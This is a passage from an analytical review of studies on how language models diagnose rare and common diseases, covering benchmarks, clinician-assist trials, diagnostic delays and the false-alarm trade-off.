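Kimi and Leftdoctor still missed more than 70% of the polychondritis cases after seeing all the results. Base rates are a weaker excuse for these failures than for the first lists, because the findings should by then have favoured the rare disease. Wang and colleagues read the wrong final answers and sorted the errors into five types. In one type, "frequency-based matching bias", the model identifies clues to the rare disease but still chooses a more common one, which is close to underweighting.

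They found this error nine times in the 55 wrong answers on relapsing polychondritis. Kimi and Leftdoctor made it four times each, Doubao once and DeepSeek never. Models more often ignored negative evidence, such as a test result that ruled out their preferred diagnosis (21 times), or overlooked specific features of the disease (14 times). This suggests that a preference for common diseases causes some errors but not most. However, the categories are hard to separate, because a model that already favours a common disease may ignore a negative result for that reason.

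The study compares only one common disease with one rare one, so it can't isolate the effect of rarity. COPD mostly affects the lungs and has well-defined diagnostic criteria. Wang and colleagues chose relapsing polychondritis partly because doctors often miss it and because the diagnosis requires combining signs from several organs. The COPD patients were also older, with an average age of 69, compared with 46 for relapsing polychondritis. A common disease with symptoms scattered across several organs might have been just as hard to diagnose.

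### DDx-TRACE

*DDx-TRACE* (2026) tests models on 191 brain and spine cases, also from Eurorad, in which they must request the evidence themselves. A model begins with the history and can ask for one scan at a time. After each request, it gives four possible diagnoses with probabilities that add up to 100%.

Physicians rated how rare and how difficult each case was. The average score of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, was fairly similar for more common and rarer cases, and for easier and harder ones. The developers conclude that the main obstacle is planning which evidence to obtain, not the difficulty of individual cases.

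This result is weak evidence about rarity. The physicians rated 146 cases as rare and 28 as extremely rare, leaving only 17 cases of more common diseases for comparison. They also agreed poorly on rarity, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.19, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Senior physicians settled the disagreements, most of which were about whether a case was rare or extremely rare. Errors in these labels would make the groups look more alike than they are. As with RadM-Bench's teaching set, the common-disease cases may also have been unusually hard.

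*DDx-TRACE* offers better evidence that missing information lowers scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average diagnosis score of five models was 0.26 with the history alone, 0.39 when they requested their own scans, and 0.58 when they also received an expert's written description of what each scan showed. Much of the difficulty was therefore in reading the images, and a model that misreads a scan can miss a rare disease without any bias against it.

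RadM-Bench is more useful than a benchmark that records only rankings because it records the probabilities a model gives to diagnoses. The score is the total probability given to acceptable diagnoses minus the total given to unacceptable ones. Gemini 3 Flash finished with an average score of 0.53 and GPT-5.4 with 0.18, so they gave acceptable diagnoses about 77% and 59% of the probability, respectively. If the developers compared these figures for common and rare diseases after each scan, they could see whether models respond less to evidence for rare ones. To establish underweighting, they would also need to know how much each scan should have changed the probabilities.

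### Averages, case selection and tuning

How researchers average their results can also reverse the gap. The matching tool built by Jiang, Fu and colleagues was more accurate on less rare diseases than on ultra-rare ones when every patient counted equally. When they gave every disease equal weight, its top-1 accuracy was 12.7% on the less rare diseases and 23.3% on the ultra-rare ones. One well-known disease, neurofibromatosis type 1, accounted for more than a third of the patients in the less rare group. For the language models they tested, weighting diseases equally shrank the gap but did not reverse it.

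Accuracy on RareArena, another rare-disease benchmark, did not decline as diseases became rarer. Its developers instead linked accuracy to how often medical papers mention a disease. The benchmark's cases are published case reports, and the number of reports on a disease doesn't necessarily reflect how many people have it. Some rare diseases are written about often, so a test that favors them may show no penalty for rarity.

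None of these comparisons includes a base model. Wang and colleagues say they used models in their "original form", meaning that they did not adapt them to the task, but the public interfaces they used offer tuned versions. In RadM-Bench, the Qwen and Llama models are tuned "Instruct" releases. With the same tuning, Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking did better on rare diseases than on common ones in one half of RadM-Bench and worse in the other, so the direction of the gap doesn't reliably show what tuning did.

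RadM-Bench's written histories could still be useful for comparing Olmo 3 before and after DPO. Each case would be compared with itself, so the difference in difficulty between common and rare cases would matter less. The 164 rare teaching cases would be a reasonable start, but a test on routine patients would need many more than 31 cases.

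## Misleading cues, incomplete histories and atypical presentations

Models also make the opposite mistake and choose a striking disease over a more probable one. In one experiment, adding one detail to a case, such as a recent trip abroad, led models to do this in 85% of their answers. In other tests, models ignored a decisive finding, stopped looking for evidence too soon, or missed a common disease that lacked its textbook symptoms. Some of these errors can make a model miss a rare disease even if it gives that disease the weight the available evidence warrants.

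### The traveller with a fever

Nadkarni and Omar, in *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, tested 22 models on 100 common outpatient problems, each in two versions. In one problem, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and aching muscles for five days, and the most probable diagnosis is an upper respiratory tract infection. The second version adds that he came back from Nigeria about a week ago, which suggests malaria. In both versions, the model must choose the most probable diagnosis from the same four options. Physicians on the team revised or removed any case in which the cue plausibly made the suggested diagnosis the right answer.

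The team also gave 21 of the problems to 47 clinicians, eight of them medical students. These are the results on those 21:

| Group | Chose the suggested diagnosis: no cue, cue | Chose the answer in the key: no cue, cue |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.0%, 27.8% | 86.3%, 54.6% |
| All 22 models | 1.4%, 84.9% | 90.9%, 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.1%, 59.4% | 99.1%, 39.0% |

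Every model followed the cue more often than the clinicians did, from 54% of the time for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemma 4 26B, a small open model.

If the answer key is right, a model that chooses malaria for this patient is overweighting it. But the cue, a trip to Nigeria, greatly raises the odds of malaria, and the team had to judge from prevalence data and guidelines whether malaria was then more likely than a common virus. After seeing the cue, the clinicians agreed with the key only 55% of the time. When they chose the suggested diagnosis, in a third of cases it was because they thought it the most probable. They said they were ruling out a serious disease in only about 1% of cases.

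The cue also seems to have been unusually effective on the 21 shared problems. Across all 100 problems, it raised the share of answers with the suggested diagnosis from 23% to 58% for the 20 models in the main panel. Every problem contributed the same number of answers, so the share on the other 79 must have risen from about 29% to 50%, an increase of 21 percentage points, compared with 87 on the shared problems. Even without a cue, the models agreed with the key on those 79 only about 54% of the time. No outside clinicians answered those problems, so it is unclear whether the models were wrong or the key is debatable. The experiment is good evidence that a vivid detail can sway models more than clinicians, but 85% is probably not a typical rate.

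With the cue present, the three strongest models chose the suggested diagnosis in 51% of answers across all 100 problems. This fell to 26% when they were instructed to prioritise base rates and rose to 73% when they were instructed to avoid missing rare or serious diseases. With the base-rate instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 matched the answer key 75% of the time with or without the cue. However, the suggested diagnosis is never correct in this test, so a model could ignore every travel history without losing points. In a clinic, the base-rate instruction could be dangerous because some travellers do have malaria.

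Nadkarni and Omar turned off the models' reasoning, so models that reason before answering might do better. The experiment also can't show what tuning contributed, because it included no base models. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that tuned models simply default to the most common disease. The models may instead follow associations in their training text. Textbooks and exam questions seldom mention a trip to Nigeria unless it matters, so a model could learn to treat such a detail as decisive. If a model already favoured malaria before preference tuning, the sharpening described earlier would make it favour malaria more strongly.

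A smaller study also suggests that a familiar diagnosis is not always a common one. In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a British exam for physicians and classified its mistakes. In its faster mode, the model got 30 of 579 answers wrong. Availability bias, which they define as overestimating a diagnosis because it is familiar or overrepresented in the training data, was one of the two main types of error. Their example is a model that suspects breast cancer in a young woman with a mobile lump, although a benign fibroadenoma is far more common in such patients.

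### Findings that should change the diagnosis

Models can also react too little to a detail. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of cases from DDXPlus, a dataset of simulated patients covering 49 diseases. They chose patients whose two leading diagnoses differed in probability by less than 0.5%. A language model then rewrote each case, replacing the findings that favoured the original diagnosis with findings that favoured its rival and leaving the rest almost unchanged.

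Chen, Zhu and colleagues' main measure is the bias trap rate, which is how often a model that diagnosed the original case correctly gives the altered case the same diagnosis. They tested 17 systems and describe the rates as severe, even for leading models that did well on the original cases. GPT-5 ignored the changed findings in more than 35% of its errors. In the rest, it identified them but analysed them too little or explained them away.

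This resembles underweighting, because the model disregards evidence that should have changed its answer. But the two diagnoses were almost equally probable beforehand, so the error isn't a preference for common diseases. The cases look reasonably good, since four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and approved 96% of them. However, GPT-5 was also one of three models used to decide which pairs to keep, which could have made the test somewhat easier for it.

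Models give too much weight to a trip to Nigeria and too little to a symptom that settles the diagnosis, possibly because the trip is strongly associated with one disease, whereas many diseases share any given symptom. If so, models could overweight a rare disease with a well-known clue and underweight one with unremarkable symptoms. An average over all rare diseases would then hide both errors.

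### Probabilities taken from the next word

A single chosen answer reveals little about how much weight a model gives the alternatives. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tried to extract that weight as a probability. They used records of 660 hospital patients, of whom 43% had sepsis, 16% had an arrhythmia and 11% had congestive heart failure. A template turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into text. Gao and colleagues call the probability they wanted to extract the "pre-test probability", but it differs from a base rate because it takes these measurements into account and is "pre-test" only with respect to further tests.

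They tried three methods on two tuned models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the chat version of Llama 3 70B:

- They asked whether the patient had the disease, offered "A. Yes" and "B. No", and converted the model's scores for the two letters into a probability.
- They asked the model to state a percentage.
- They took the model's internal representation of the text and trained a conventional classifier, XGBoost, to predict the disease from it.

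For comparison, they trained XGBoost directly on the patients' measurements. They scored every method by AUROC, the chance that a patient with the disease gets a higher probability than one without it. Guessing scores 50%. The letters averaged 49.9% and the stated percentages 50.9%, so neither distinguished sick patients from healthy ones.

The letter method gave every patient a probability between 32.3% and 33.7%, whatever the disease. That is about 10 percentage points too low for sepsis and 22 too high for heart failure. These averages more likely reflect the models' mild bias toward the letter B than a tendency to underweight the most common of the three conditions and overweight the least common.

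The stated percentages were often further off. For heart failure, Llama's percentages differed from the true frequencies by an average of 77 points, so its average answer must have been at least 66% for a condition that 11% of the patients had. When the prompt also included the patient's sex, the error fell to 1 point. The relationship between sex and heart failure can't justify such a large change, so the percentages evidently depended on features of the prompt that had little to do with medicine.

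The comparison disadvantaged the language models. XGBoost had been trained on patients from the same hospital, while the language models received no examples and only a list of numbers without a patient history. Both language models are also old. XGBoost did almost as well on sepsis using the language models' internal representation as it did using the raw measurements, so the representation contained useful information that was missing from the models' answers.

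This matters when comparing a model before and after preference tuning. If tuning changed the model's bias toward the letter B, the extracted probability of every disease would shift, and the shift could look as if the model had started to underweight rare diseases. Counting the diagnoses in many sampled answers, as Nakkiran and colleagues did with trivia, avoids that problem.

### What it takes to fail a differential diagnosis

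Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, gave 21 models 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case reveals its information in stages and asks about the differential diagnosis, tests, final diagnosis and treatment. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, reports that every model got more than 90% of the final diagnoses right but failed on the differential more than 80% of the time. The paper describes the failure rates on the differential slightly more cautiously, as "often exceeding 0.80".

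Those failure rates depend heavily on the scoring. The questions ask for every option that applies, and a model failed unless it chose all the right options and none of the wrong ones. If a model judged each of eight options correctly 80% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would fail 83% of such questions (1 − 0.8⁸). A final diagnosis usually has a single right answer, so equally good judgement would produce far fewer failures.

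The gap appears smaller in other numbers from the paper. In a regression, accuracy was 21 percentage points lower on questions about the differential than on questions about the final diagnosis. Grok 4 scored 0.78 on the team's combined index, which measures the area of a five-sided chart with one corner for each type of question. Even with perfect scores on the other four types, it would have needed at least 45% on the differential to reach 0.78. If Grok 4 nevertheless failed on the differential more than 80% of the time, as the press release implies, the accuracy figures must give partial credit.

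A failure rate like this can't show that models neglect rare diseases, because a model fails whether it adds one implausible rare disease to its list or leaves out a plausible one. Rao and colleagues argue that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", but a long list with one mistake would get the same score as a list with only one diagnosis. They did not test clinicians, who might also fail often under this scoring. They also left optional reasoning settings off to test what they call "the base models", although these were all tuned.

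The study supports the narrower conclusion that models seldom reproduce an expert's full list of possible diagnoses early in a case and do considerably better on the final diagnosis. Finding out whether they lean towards common diseases would require checking which diagnoses they wrongly left out and which they wrongly added.

### Anchoring and premature closure

In the cases from the MSD Manual, the model received the next piece of information whether or not it asked. A doctor has to decide what to look for, and can go wrong by anchoring (relying too much on early information) or by premature closure (accepting a plausible diagnosis before considering all the relevant evidence).

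Premature closure can cause a model to miss a rare disease even when it weighs the available evidence correctly. In the running example, the odds of the rare disease R against the common disease C are 1 to 100 until someone discovers the findings that point to R. A model that never orders the test for those findings can correctly estimate the probability of R at about 1% and still miss every patient who has it.

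*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 complex cases of blood cancer. The models had to request information one item at a time over three rounds and gave a diagnosis in each round. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, earned 68% of the available marks for diagnosis, reasoning and treatment.

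Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were not fully correct, 212 (66%) were still not fully correct in the third round. Braitsch and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, but marking became stricter in later rounds, when full credit required details such as the molecular subtype. About half of the diagnoses that were fully correct in the first round lost full marks by the third, mostly for this reason. A model could also revise a diagnosis well and still not get full marks. In one case, models sensibly changed their diagnosis from myelodysplastic syndrome to acute myeloid leukaemia as the disease progressed, but got only partial credit because they left out part of the classification.

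The evidence for premature closure is stronger. Models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, and often missed genetic results that doctors need to choose a treatment. Models that obtained more information were also more accurate (a correlation of 0.69), although a better model might do both without one causing the other. The team found bias or faulty process in only 8.8% of the 1,008 reasoning traces it reviewed, so most failures left no obvious sign in the model's explanation.

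Models also differed greatly in how often they corrected early errors. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. Anchoring is evidently avoidable in tuned language models.

Models are similarly ready to commit to a diagnosis in psychiatric cases. In *Ask Before You Diagnose*, Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,048 notes from a Romanian hospital. Psychiatrists had marked where in each note the evidence became sufficient for a diagnosis, if it ever did. Even when instructed to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, most models diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that the psychiatrists considered undiagnosable.

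When Presacan and colleagues revealed the notes one section at a time, models often made a diagnosis too early, and these diagnoses were less accurate than those made on time. Instructions to ask for more information reduced premature diagnoses, but the models then withheld more diagnoses that the evidence supported. For a patient with a rare disease, the extra caution would help only if the model then requested the right test.

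Models can do better when given the results, as DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao did with relapsing polychondritis. Prompting such models to gather more evidence might help more than trying to raise the weight they give rare diseases.

### Common diseases without their usual findings

Evidence on atypical presentations is limited. The ideal test would replace a patient's typical findings with atypical ones and measure the change in the probability the model assigns to the disease. The studies below instead compare different patients or report only atypical cases. *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine*, a review of research on misdiagnosis, also found that definitions of "atypical" varied even among studies of the same disease.

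The proportion of heart attacks that count as atypical depends heavily on the definition. *Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction* (2026) describes a registry of 3,501 heart attacks. Almost 40% of the patients lacked typical chest pain, but only 4.8% had no pain in the chest or upper abdomen. The true share without pain may be higher, because a registry includes only the heart attacks that doctors recognised.

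A good diagnostician should also give a heart attack less weight when the patient has no chest or upper abdominal pain. Suppose that 80% of patients who have nausea and fatigue for other reasons have no such pain, compared with 4.8% of heart attack patients. The absence of pain then has a likelihood ratio of 0.048/0.8, or 0.06, which would lower odds of 1:10 for a heart attack to about 1:170. Ranking a heart attack lower on the list would be correct, although an electrocardiogram might still be worthwhile because a missed heart attack can be fatal.

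The most direct comparison comes from symptom checkers, programs that ask patients about their symptoms and suggest possible causes. *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* (2024) used 84 typical and 16 atypical cases of heart attack. These are the average shares of cases in which the programs listed a heart attack:

| Position on the list | Typical cases | Atypical cases |
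|---|---|---|
| First | 52.5% | 24.0% |
| Top three | 78.1% | 43.8% |
| Top five | 84.2% | 48.4% |

The difference in first-place rankings was not statistically significant (p = 0.064), but the other two differences were. The disease is the same in both columns, so its rarity can't explain the gap. Some of the drop was probably appropriate, but leaving a heart attack out of the top five in half of the atypical cases is a serious failure. The results may not carry over to language models, which work differently from traditional symptom checkers.

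The main evidence on language models is an early study of GPT-4, *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation* (Shikino, Shimizu and colleagues, 2024). It used 25 Japanese cases, which physicians sorted into four levels of atypicality. GPT-4 ranked the right diagnosis first in only three cases and in the top five in 11. Those 11 were nine of the 15 less atypical cases but only two of the ten more atypical ones (p = 0.048). GPT-4 ranked a heart attack second and left an aortic dissection off its list.

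The journal had published the cases only a week before the test, so GPT-4 could not have memorised them. But each case description included an initial misdiagnosis, which made the cases difficult by design. Shikino and colleagues had no typical versions of the same diseases for comparison, and some of their "common" diseases are not common. For example, GPT-4 missed one of the most atypical cases, which was acute myeloid leukaemia, a rare disease. The difference between the two groups may therefore partly reflect which diseases they contained.

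*Think Like a Doctor* (2026), which describes a system that diagnoses patients through conversation, gives a clearer example of relying too much on textbook descriptions. In older people, an infection such as pneumonia can cause falls, confusion or weakness without more specific symptoms. The system often mistook these for signs of a neurological problem. Atypical presentations in older patients accounted for 21 errors, or 13% of those analysed. Pneumonia and urinary tract infections are very common in this age group, so more attention to base rates might have helped. Unusual presentations may also be why o3 did worse on common diseases in RadM-Bench's teaching cases than in its routine ones.

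Medical images offer a stricter test of whether models can identify unusual findings. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) compares models on 100 images of typical anatomy and 100 of atypical anatomy. GPT-5 was 36 percentage points less accurate on the atypical images, and more reasoning did not improve its accuracy on them. Almost everyone has two kidneys, but a clear scan that shows one should outweigh that base rate. A model that answers "two" is either giving the image too little weight or failing to read it properly, and accuracy alone can't show which. The images show atypical anatomy rather than atypical presentations of disease, so the result is only indirect evidence about diagnosis.

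More recent models judged urgency well in one test. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 case descriptions in Chinese, some with atypical symptoms or falsely reassuring remarks. The models chose the right level of care 89% of the time, and four of the six sent every emergency to the emergency department. The paper does not report separate results for the atypical cases, so the average could hide a few failures on them.

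They contrast their findings with a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies such as stroke but recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of all emergencies. When friends or relatives in the story played down the symptoms, its advice in borderline cases changed significantly, mostly towards less urgent care. A relative's reassurance can thus lead a model to dismiss a serious disease, the opposite of the effect that the trip to Nigeria had.

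## What wrong and right suggestions do to clinicians and patients

Doctors recognise more rare diseases when a language model gives them a list of diagnoses that includes the correct one. If the list omits it, they rarely think of it themselves. An omission can therefore lead to a missed diagnosis, whatever caused the omission. No study described here traces patient harm to preference tuning. The studies all used tuned models, and most measured answers to written cases rather than patient outcomes.

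### Rare blood diseases at a hospital in Chengdu

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested seven models and then 28 doctors on nine rare blood diseases at West China Hospital. In the retrospective part, each model read the admission records of 158 patients. The hospital had never released these records, so the models had probably not been trained on them. The team removed any stated diagnosis but kept descriptions of scans and biopsies. They asked each model for the ten most likely diagnoses without mentioning rare diseases, so the models could answer with common ones.

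OpenAI's o1-preview, since superseded, did best. It listed the right disease in 70.3% of cases, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.577. A case scores at most 1/2 on that measure when the right disease is ranked below first, so o1-preview must have ranked it first in at least 45% of cases and lower in at most 25%. It left the disease off the list in about 30%.

Yu and colleagues note that every model's mean reciprocal rank was below its top-10 accuracy, and say this fits how doctors consider common diseases before rare ones. But the same gap would appear if the diseases ranked above the right one were all rare. A lack of information explains some of the failures better. All seven models did poorly on the same four diseases, whose admission records contained fewer diagnostic keywords than those of the other diseases. Medical journals have also published less about these four than about most of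 the rest.

In the prospective part, 28 doctors each diagnosed five of the cases. Seven had just finished residency, seven were attending physicians from other specialties, and 14 were haematologists at two levels of seniority. Each doctor answered first from the record alone, then after seeing o1's ten suggestions, and again after reading its reasoning.

Scores rose significantly after the doctors saw the list, but did not rise significantly further after they saw the reasoning. The improvement came from the recent residents and the doctors from other specialties. The haematologists started higher and did not improve significantly. After seeing the list, the four groups no longer differed significantly, although with seven doctors in each, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

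### When the right disease was not on the list

Yu and colleagues call the model's output "biased" whenever it failed to give the right diagnosis, whether or not it favored common diseases. The odds that a doctor's second answer failed to improve were 45.9 times as high with biased output as with correct output (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 5,868). For the third answer, they were 54.2 times as high (7.3 to 6,921).

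Intervals this wide usually mean that one outcome never occurred in one of the groups. A back-calculation from the two odds ratios gives these counts for the 140 answers:

| | Right diagnosis on the list | Right diagnosis missing |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 101 | 39 |
| Improved after the list | 37 | 0 |
| Improved after the reasoning | 41 | 0 |

The zeros would make an ordinary odds ratio infinite. The team used a correction, Firth's method, which in a simple table like this amounts to adding half an answer to each cell. For the second answer, that gives

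$$\frac{39.5 \times 37.5}{64.5 \times 0.5} = 45.9$$

and the counts for the third answer reproduce 54.2 in the same way.

The result is therefore less dramatic than a 46-fold effect sounds. An answer counted as improved only if the doctor reached the correct diagnosis, and a list without that diagnosis gave the doctor little help in reaching it. The data are consistent with odds ratios from 6 to several thousand, so the exact figure means little. Even the lower limit may be too high, because the calculation treats the 140 answers as independent although each doctor gave five.

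The odds ratio also groups unchanged answers with those that got worse. Yu and colleagues report that some answers did get worse, but the ratio can't show how often a wrong list misled a doctor who had been right. The doctors gave the wrong lists low ratings, but they did so after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that they had noticed the errors.

When the right disease was on the list, 37% of these doctors' answers improved. If preference tuning removed a rare disease from a list that would otherwise have included it, roughly that share of their answers would not improve. The real loss could be smaller, because the diseases that only just make a model's list may also be the ones doctors find hardest to accept.

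### Forty orthopaedic cases

In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with newer models and 42 orthopaedic doctors in China. They used symptom descriptions from a national registry to write 40 short cases, each of a different rare disease. Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT-5.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave the right main diagnosis in 36 cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 27.

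The doctors first diagnosed all 40 cases alone. Later the same day, they diagnosed them again after seeing Claude's main diagnosis, five alternatives and a brief rationale, with a warning that these might be wrong. Their average accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points:

| Doctors | Alone | With Claude's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 27 intermediate | 42.2% | 68.8% |
| 15 senior | 58.7% | 83.3% |

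Of the 1,680 pairs of answers, 435 went from wrong to right and none went from right to wrong. The lack of harmful changes is weak reassurance, because Claude had few opportunities to mislead anyone. Its main diagnosis was wrong in four cases, and in those cases no more than half of either group had been right on their own. So in at most 80 pairs, Claude's main diagnosis was wrong and the doctor had started out right.

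Doctors also often failed to benefit from correct suggestions. After seeing the suggestions, they still got 437 answers wrong, at least 269 of them in cases where Claude's main diagnosis was correct. When a doctor was initially wrong and Claude was right, the doctor stayed wrong at least 38% of the time. Some of these answers may have been near misses, since "dystonia" was marked wrong when the correct answer was "primary hereditary dystonia", but naming the right rare disease evidently doesn't always persuade a doctor.

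The size of the improvement is uncertain. The study had no control group that simply looked at the cases twice, and the doctors could not consult books or websites as they normally would. The cases were also text only, which suits a language model better than an orthopaedic surgeon who relies on scans. And because every patient had a rare disease, the study could not detect whether suggestions also lead doctors to diagnose rare diseases in patients who have common ones.

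However, doctors may go on trusting an AI's judgement after new clinical information contradicts it, according to a recent study by Aranzazu Viñas of the University of the Basque Country, whom Spichak (2026) interviewed for *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases*. Viñas expects such errors to be harder to spot in rare diseases, where the evidence is poorer.

### Choosing the first specialist

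A patient who first sees the wrong kind of doctor can lose time before anyone attempts a diagnosis. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models*, gave 14 models 629 rare-disease cases and asked them to choose the first specialty from a list of 30. Many cases had several acceptable answers. Accuracy ranged from 43.8% to 71.4%, so even the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, chose an unsuitable specialty in 28.6% of cases.

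The cases came from five datasets, and in most of them a single specialty was acceptable for the majority of patients. Always choosing the most frequently acceptable specialty in each dataset would have been right for 432 of the 629 cases, or 69%. The models did not know those frequencies, but a score close to 71.4% is possible without much understanding of individual patients.

The 78 cases the team drew from published reports are a better test, because no specialty was acceptable for more than a third of them. On these, the models averaged 59.8%, compared with 49.1% for three nurses and 45.7% for three computer science graduates with no medical training. The models' lead over both groups was statistically significant, but six people are too few to represent nurses or the public. Song and colleagues also followed no patients, so they could not measure whether a better first referral leads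 to an earlier diagnosis.

### Eighteen diagnoses from 376 unsolved cases

In June 2026, the journal NEJM AI published a study in which a model's suggestions led to confirmed diagnoses for real patients. Researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI used o3 Deep Research, an OpenAI reasoning model that searches the literature, to re-examine 376 cases that specialists had failed to solve. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) gives the results for each group:

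| Group | Cases diagnosed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Early psychosis | 2 of 15 | 13% |
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 4 of 61 | 7% |
| Sudden unexpected death | 2 of 200 | 1% |
| All groups | 18 of 376 | 5% |

For each case, the model received the patient's findings in standard terms, a filtered table of genetic variants and, usually, genetic data from both parents. It had to propose the most plausible genetic explanation and justify it. At least two team members reviewed every proposal. A proposal counted as a diagnosis only after experts had classified the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a certified laboratory had confirmed the variant, and the clinical team had told the family.

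Seven of the 18 diagnoses were rediscoveries, which someone outside the research team had already made but the team's records did not include. The other 11 were new. One of the 18 patients, Kyra, was nine when her mother noticed her muscle weakness and almost 28 when a genetic counsellor called with the diagnosis. It brought clarity, but her disease is currently incurable, according to ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026).

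The study shows that a tuned model can find very rare diseases when given detailed evidence. But the study is a weak test of whether the model underweights them, because specialists had selected patients in whom a genetic cause was plausible and common explanations had mostly failed. It also lacks a comparison with the model before tuning.

The researchers also did not measure the work that false leads created. If the model proposed an explanation for every case, reviewers had to deal with 358 unconfirmed proposals for 18 diagnoses, or about 20 for each. ABC News reports that the model helped specialists sift the information in six to ten minutes per case, but checking a proposal can take much longer. The Boston team plans to measure false positives, costs and changes in patients' care, according to Spichak.

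### Years without a diagnosis

Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024), in *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, surveyed 6,507 people in Europe with a confirmed rare disease, or their relatives. The median time from first symptoms to diagnosis was about nine months, but the average was 4.7 years because a quarter of patients waited five years or more. On average, patients saw a doctor within about five months of their first symptoms, so most of the delay came afterwards.

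In this survey, 73% of respondents reported a misdiagnosis, which included doctors dismissing the symptoms or calling them psychological. Their median wait was 1.3 years, compared with about 0.2 years for other respondents. Of those with a misdiagnosis, 68% said it delayed suitable care and 52% said it led to inappropriate care. These are patients' own accounts, and the survey excluded people who still had no diagnosis, some of whom may have been waiting longest.

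Faye and colleagues found no significant difference in waiting times between diseases that affect more than 1 in 100,000 people and those that affect fewer. If favouring common diseases were the main cause of delay, we might expect patients with the rarer diseases to wait longer. The result doesn't rule that cause out, since doctors may overlook all rare diseases about equally.

Some diseases can take far longer than average to diagnose. *Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases* (Batista, Valente and colleagues, 2026), a review of 23 studies, reports mean delays of 25.7 years for hereditary haemorrhagic telangiectasia, a disorder of the blood vessels, and 23 years for hereditary angioedema, which causes attacks of swelling. The mean delay for Gaucher disease was 1.2 years.

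Doctors who miss a rare disease can also give patients needless treatment for something else. In one of the reviewed studies, many patients with a narrowed windpipe received inhaled steroids for asthma they did not have. Some patients with dopa-responsive dystonia, a treatable movement disorder, had surgery because doctors thought they had cerebral palsy. Among people with myasthenia gravis, which causes muscle weakness, 30.5% of those who waited more than a year for a diagnosis had anxiety, compared with 17.4% of those who waited less. For depression, the figures were 21.9% and 13.1%. The delay may not have caused all of this difference, since anxiety can lead doctors to misread physical symptoms.

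### How many false alarms for each true find

Suggesting a rare disease more often would shorten some of these delays but also produce false alarms. In the running example, 1 in 10,000 people with some complaint has the rare disease R. Suppose a model suggests R for 90% of the people who have it and 1% of those who do not. Among a million people with the complaint, it would correctly suggest R for 90 of the 100 who have it and wrongly suggest it for 9,999 others, or about 111 false alarms for each correct suggestion.

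The ratio depends heavily on who the patients are and how readily the model raises R:

| Share of patients who have R | False alarms per true find, if raised for 1% of the others | If raised for 10% of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 111 | 1,111 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 111 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 1 |

A model that suits a genetics clinic could therefore overwhelm a family doctor. Using patients' findings helps a great deal. If the model suggested R only for the 150 people in the example whose findings point to R, it would identify 50 people with R and raise 100 false alarms. It would miss the other 50 people with R, who lack those findings.

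A selective system can produce few false alarms in practice. ThinkRare, a program at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario, applies criteria written by experts to health records and flags children for a specialist. Spichak reports 21 new diagnoses and a success rate of 70%. If the 70% is the share of fully assessed children who received a diagnosis, there were about nine false alarms. The program flags only a few of the several hundred thousand children who visit the hospital's clinics, and how many cases it misses is unknown. Its current version does not use a language model.

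No study here measured what false alarms from a language model do to patients. The closest evidence comes from newborn screening, in which a blood test sometimes wrongly suggests that a healthy baby has a rare disease. *Psychosocial Impact of False-Positive Newborn Screening Results* (2024) describes a Canadian study of 43 infants with a false alarm for a metabolic disorder. In their first year, these infants had 1.42 times as many doctor visits and 2.32 times as many hospital stays as infants with normal results. In a Chinese study, mothers worried more about their child's future after a false alarm, but fathers did not.

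*Caregivers' Emotional Responses Triggered by a False-Positive VLCADD in Newborn Screening* (2025) cites earlier research that found raised stress among parents for up to a year after a positive screening result. Follow-up tests can also reveal unrelated information. *Psychosocial issues of neonatal screening in the context of its major expansion* (2026) gives the example of a baby found to carry a single cystic fibrosis variant, which usually causes no symptoms.

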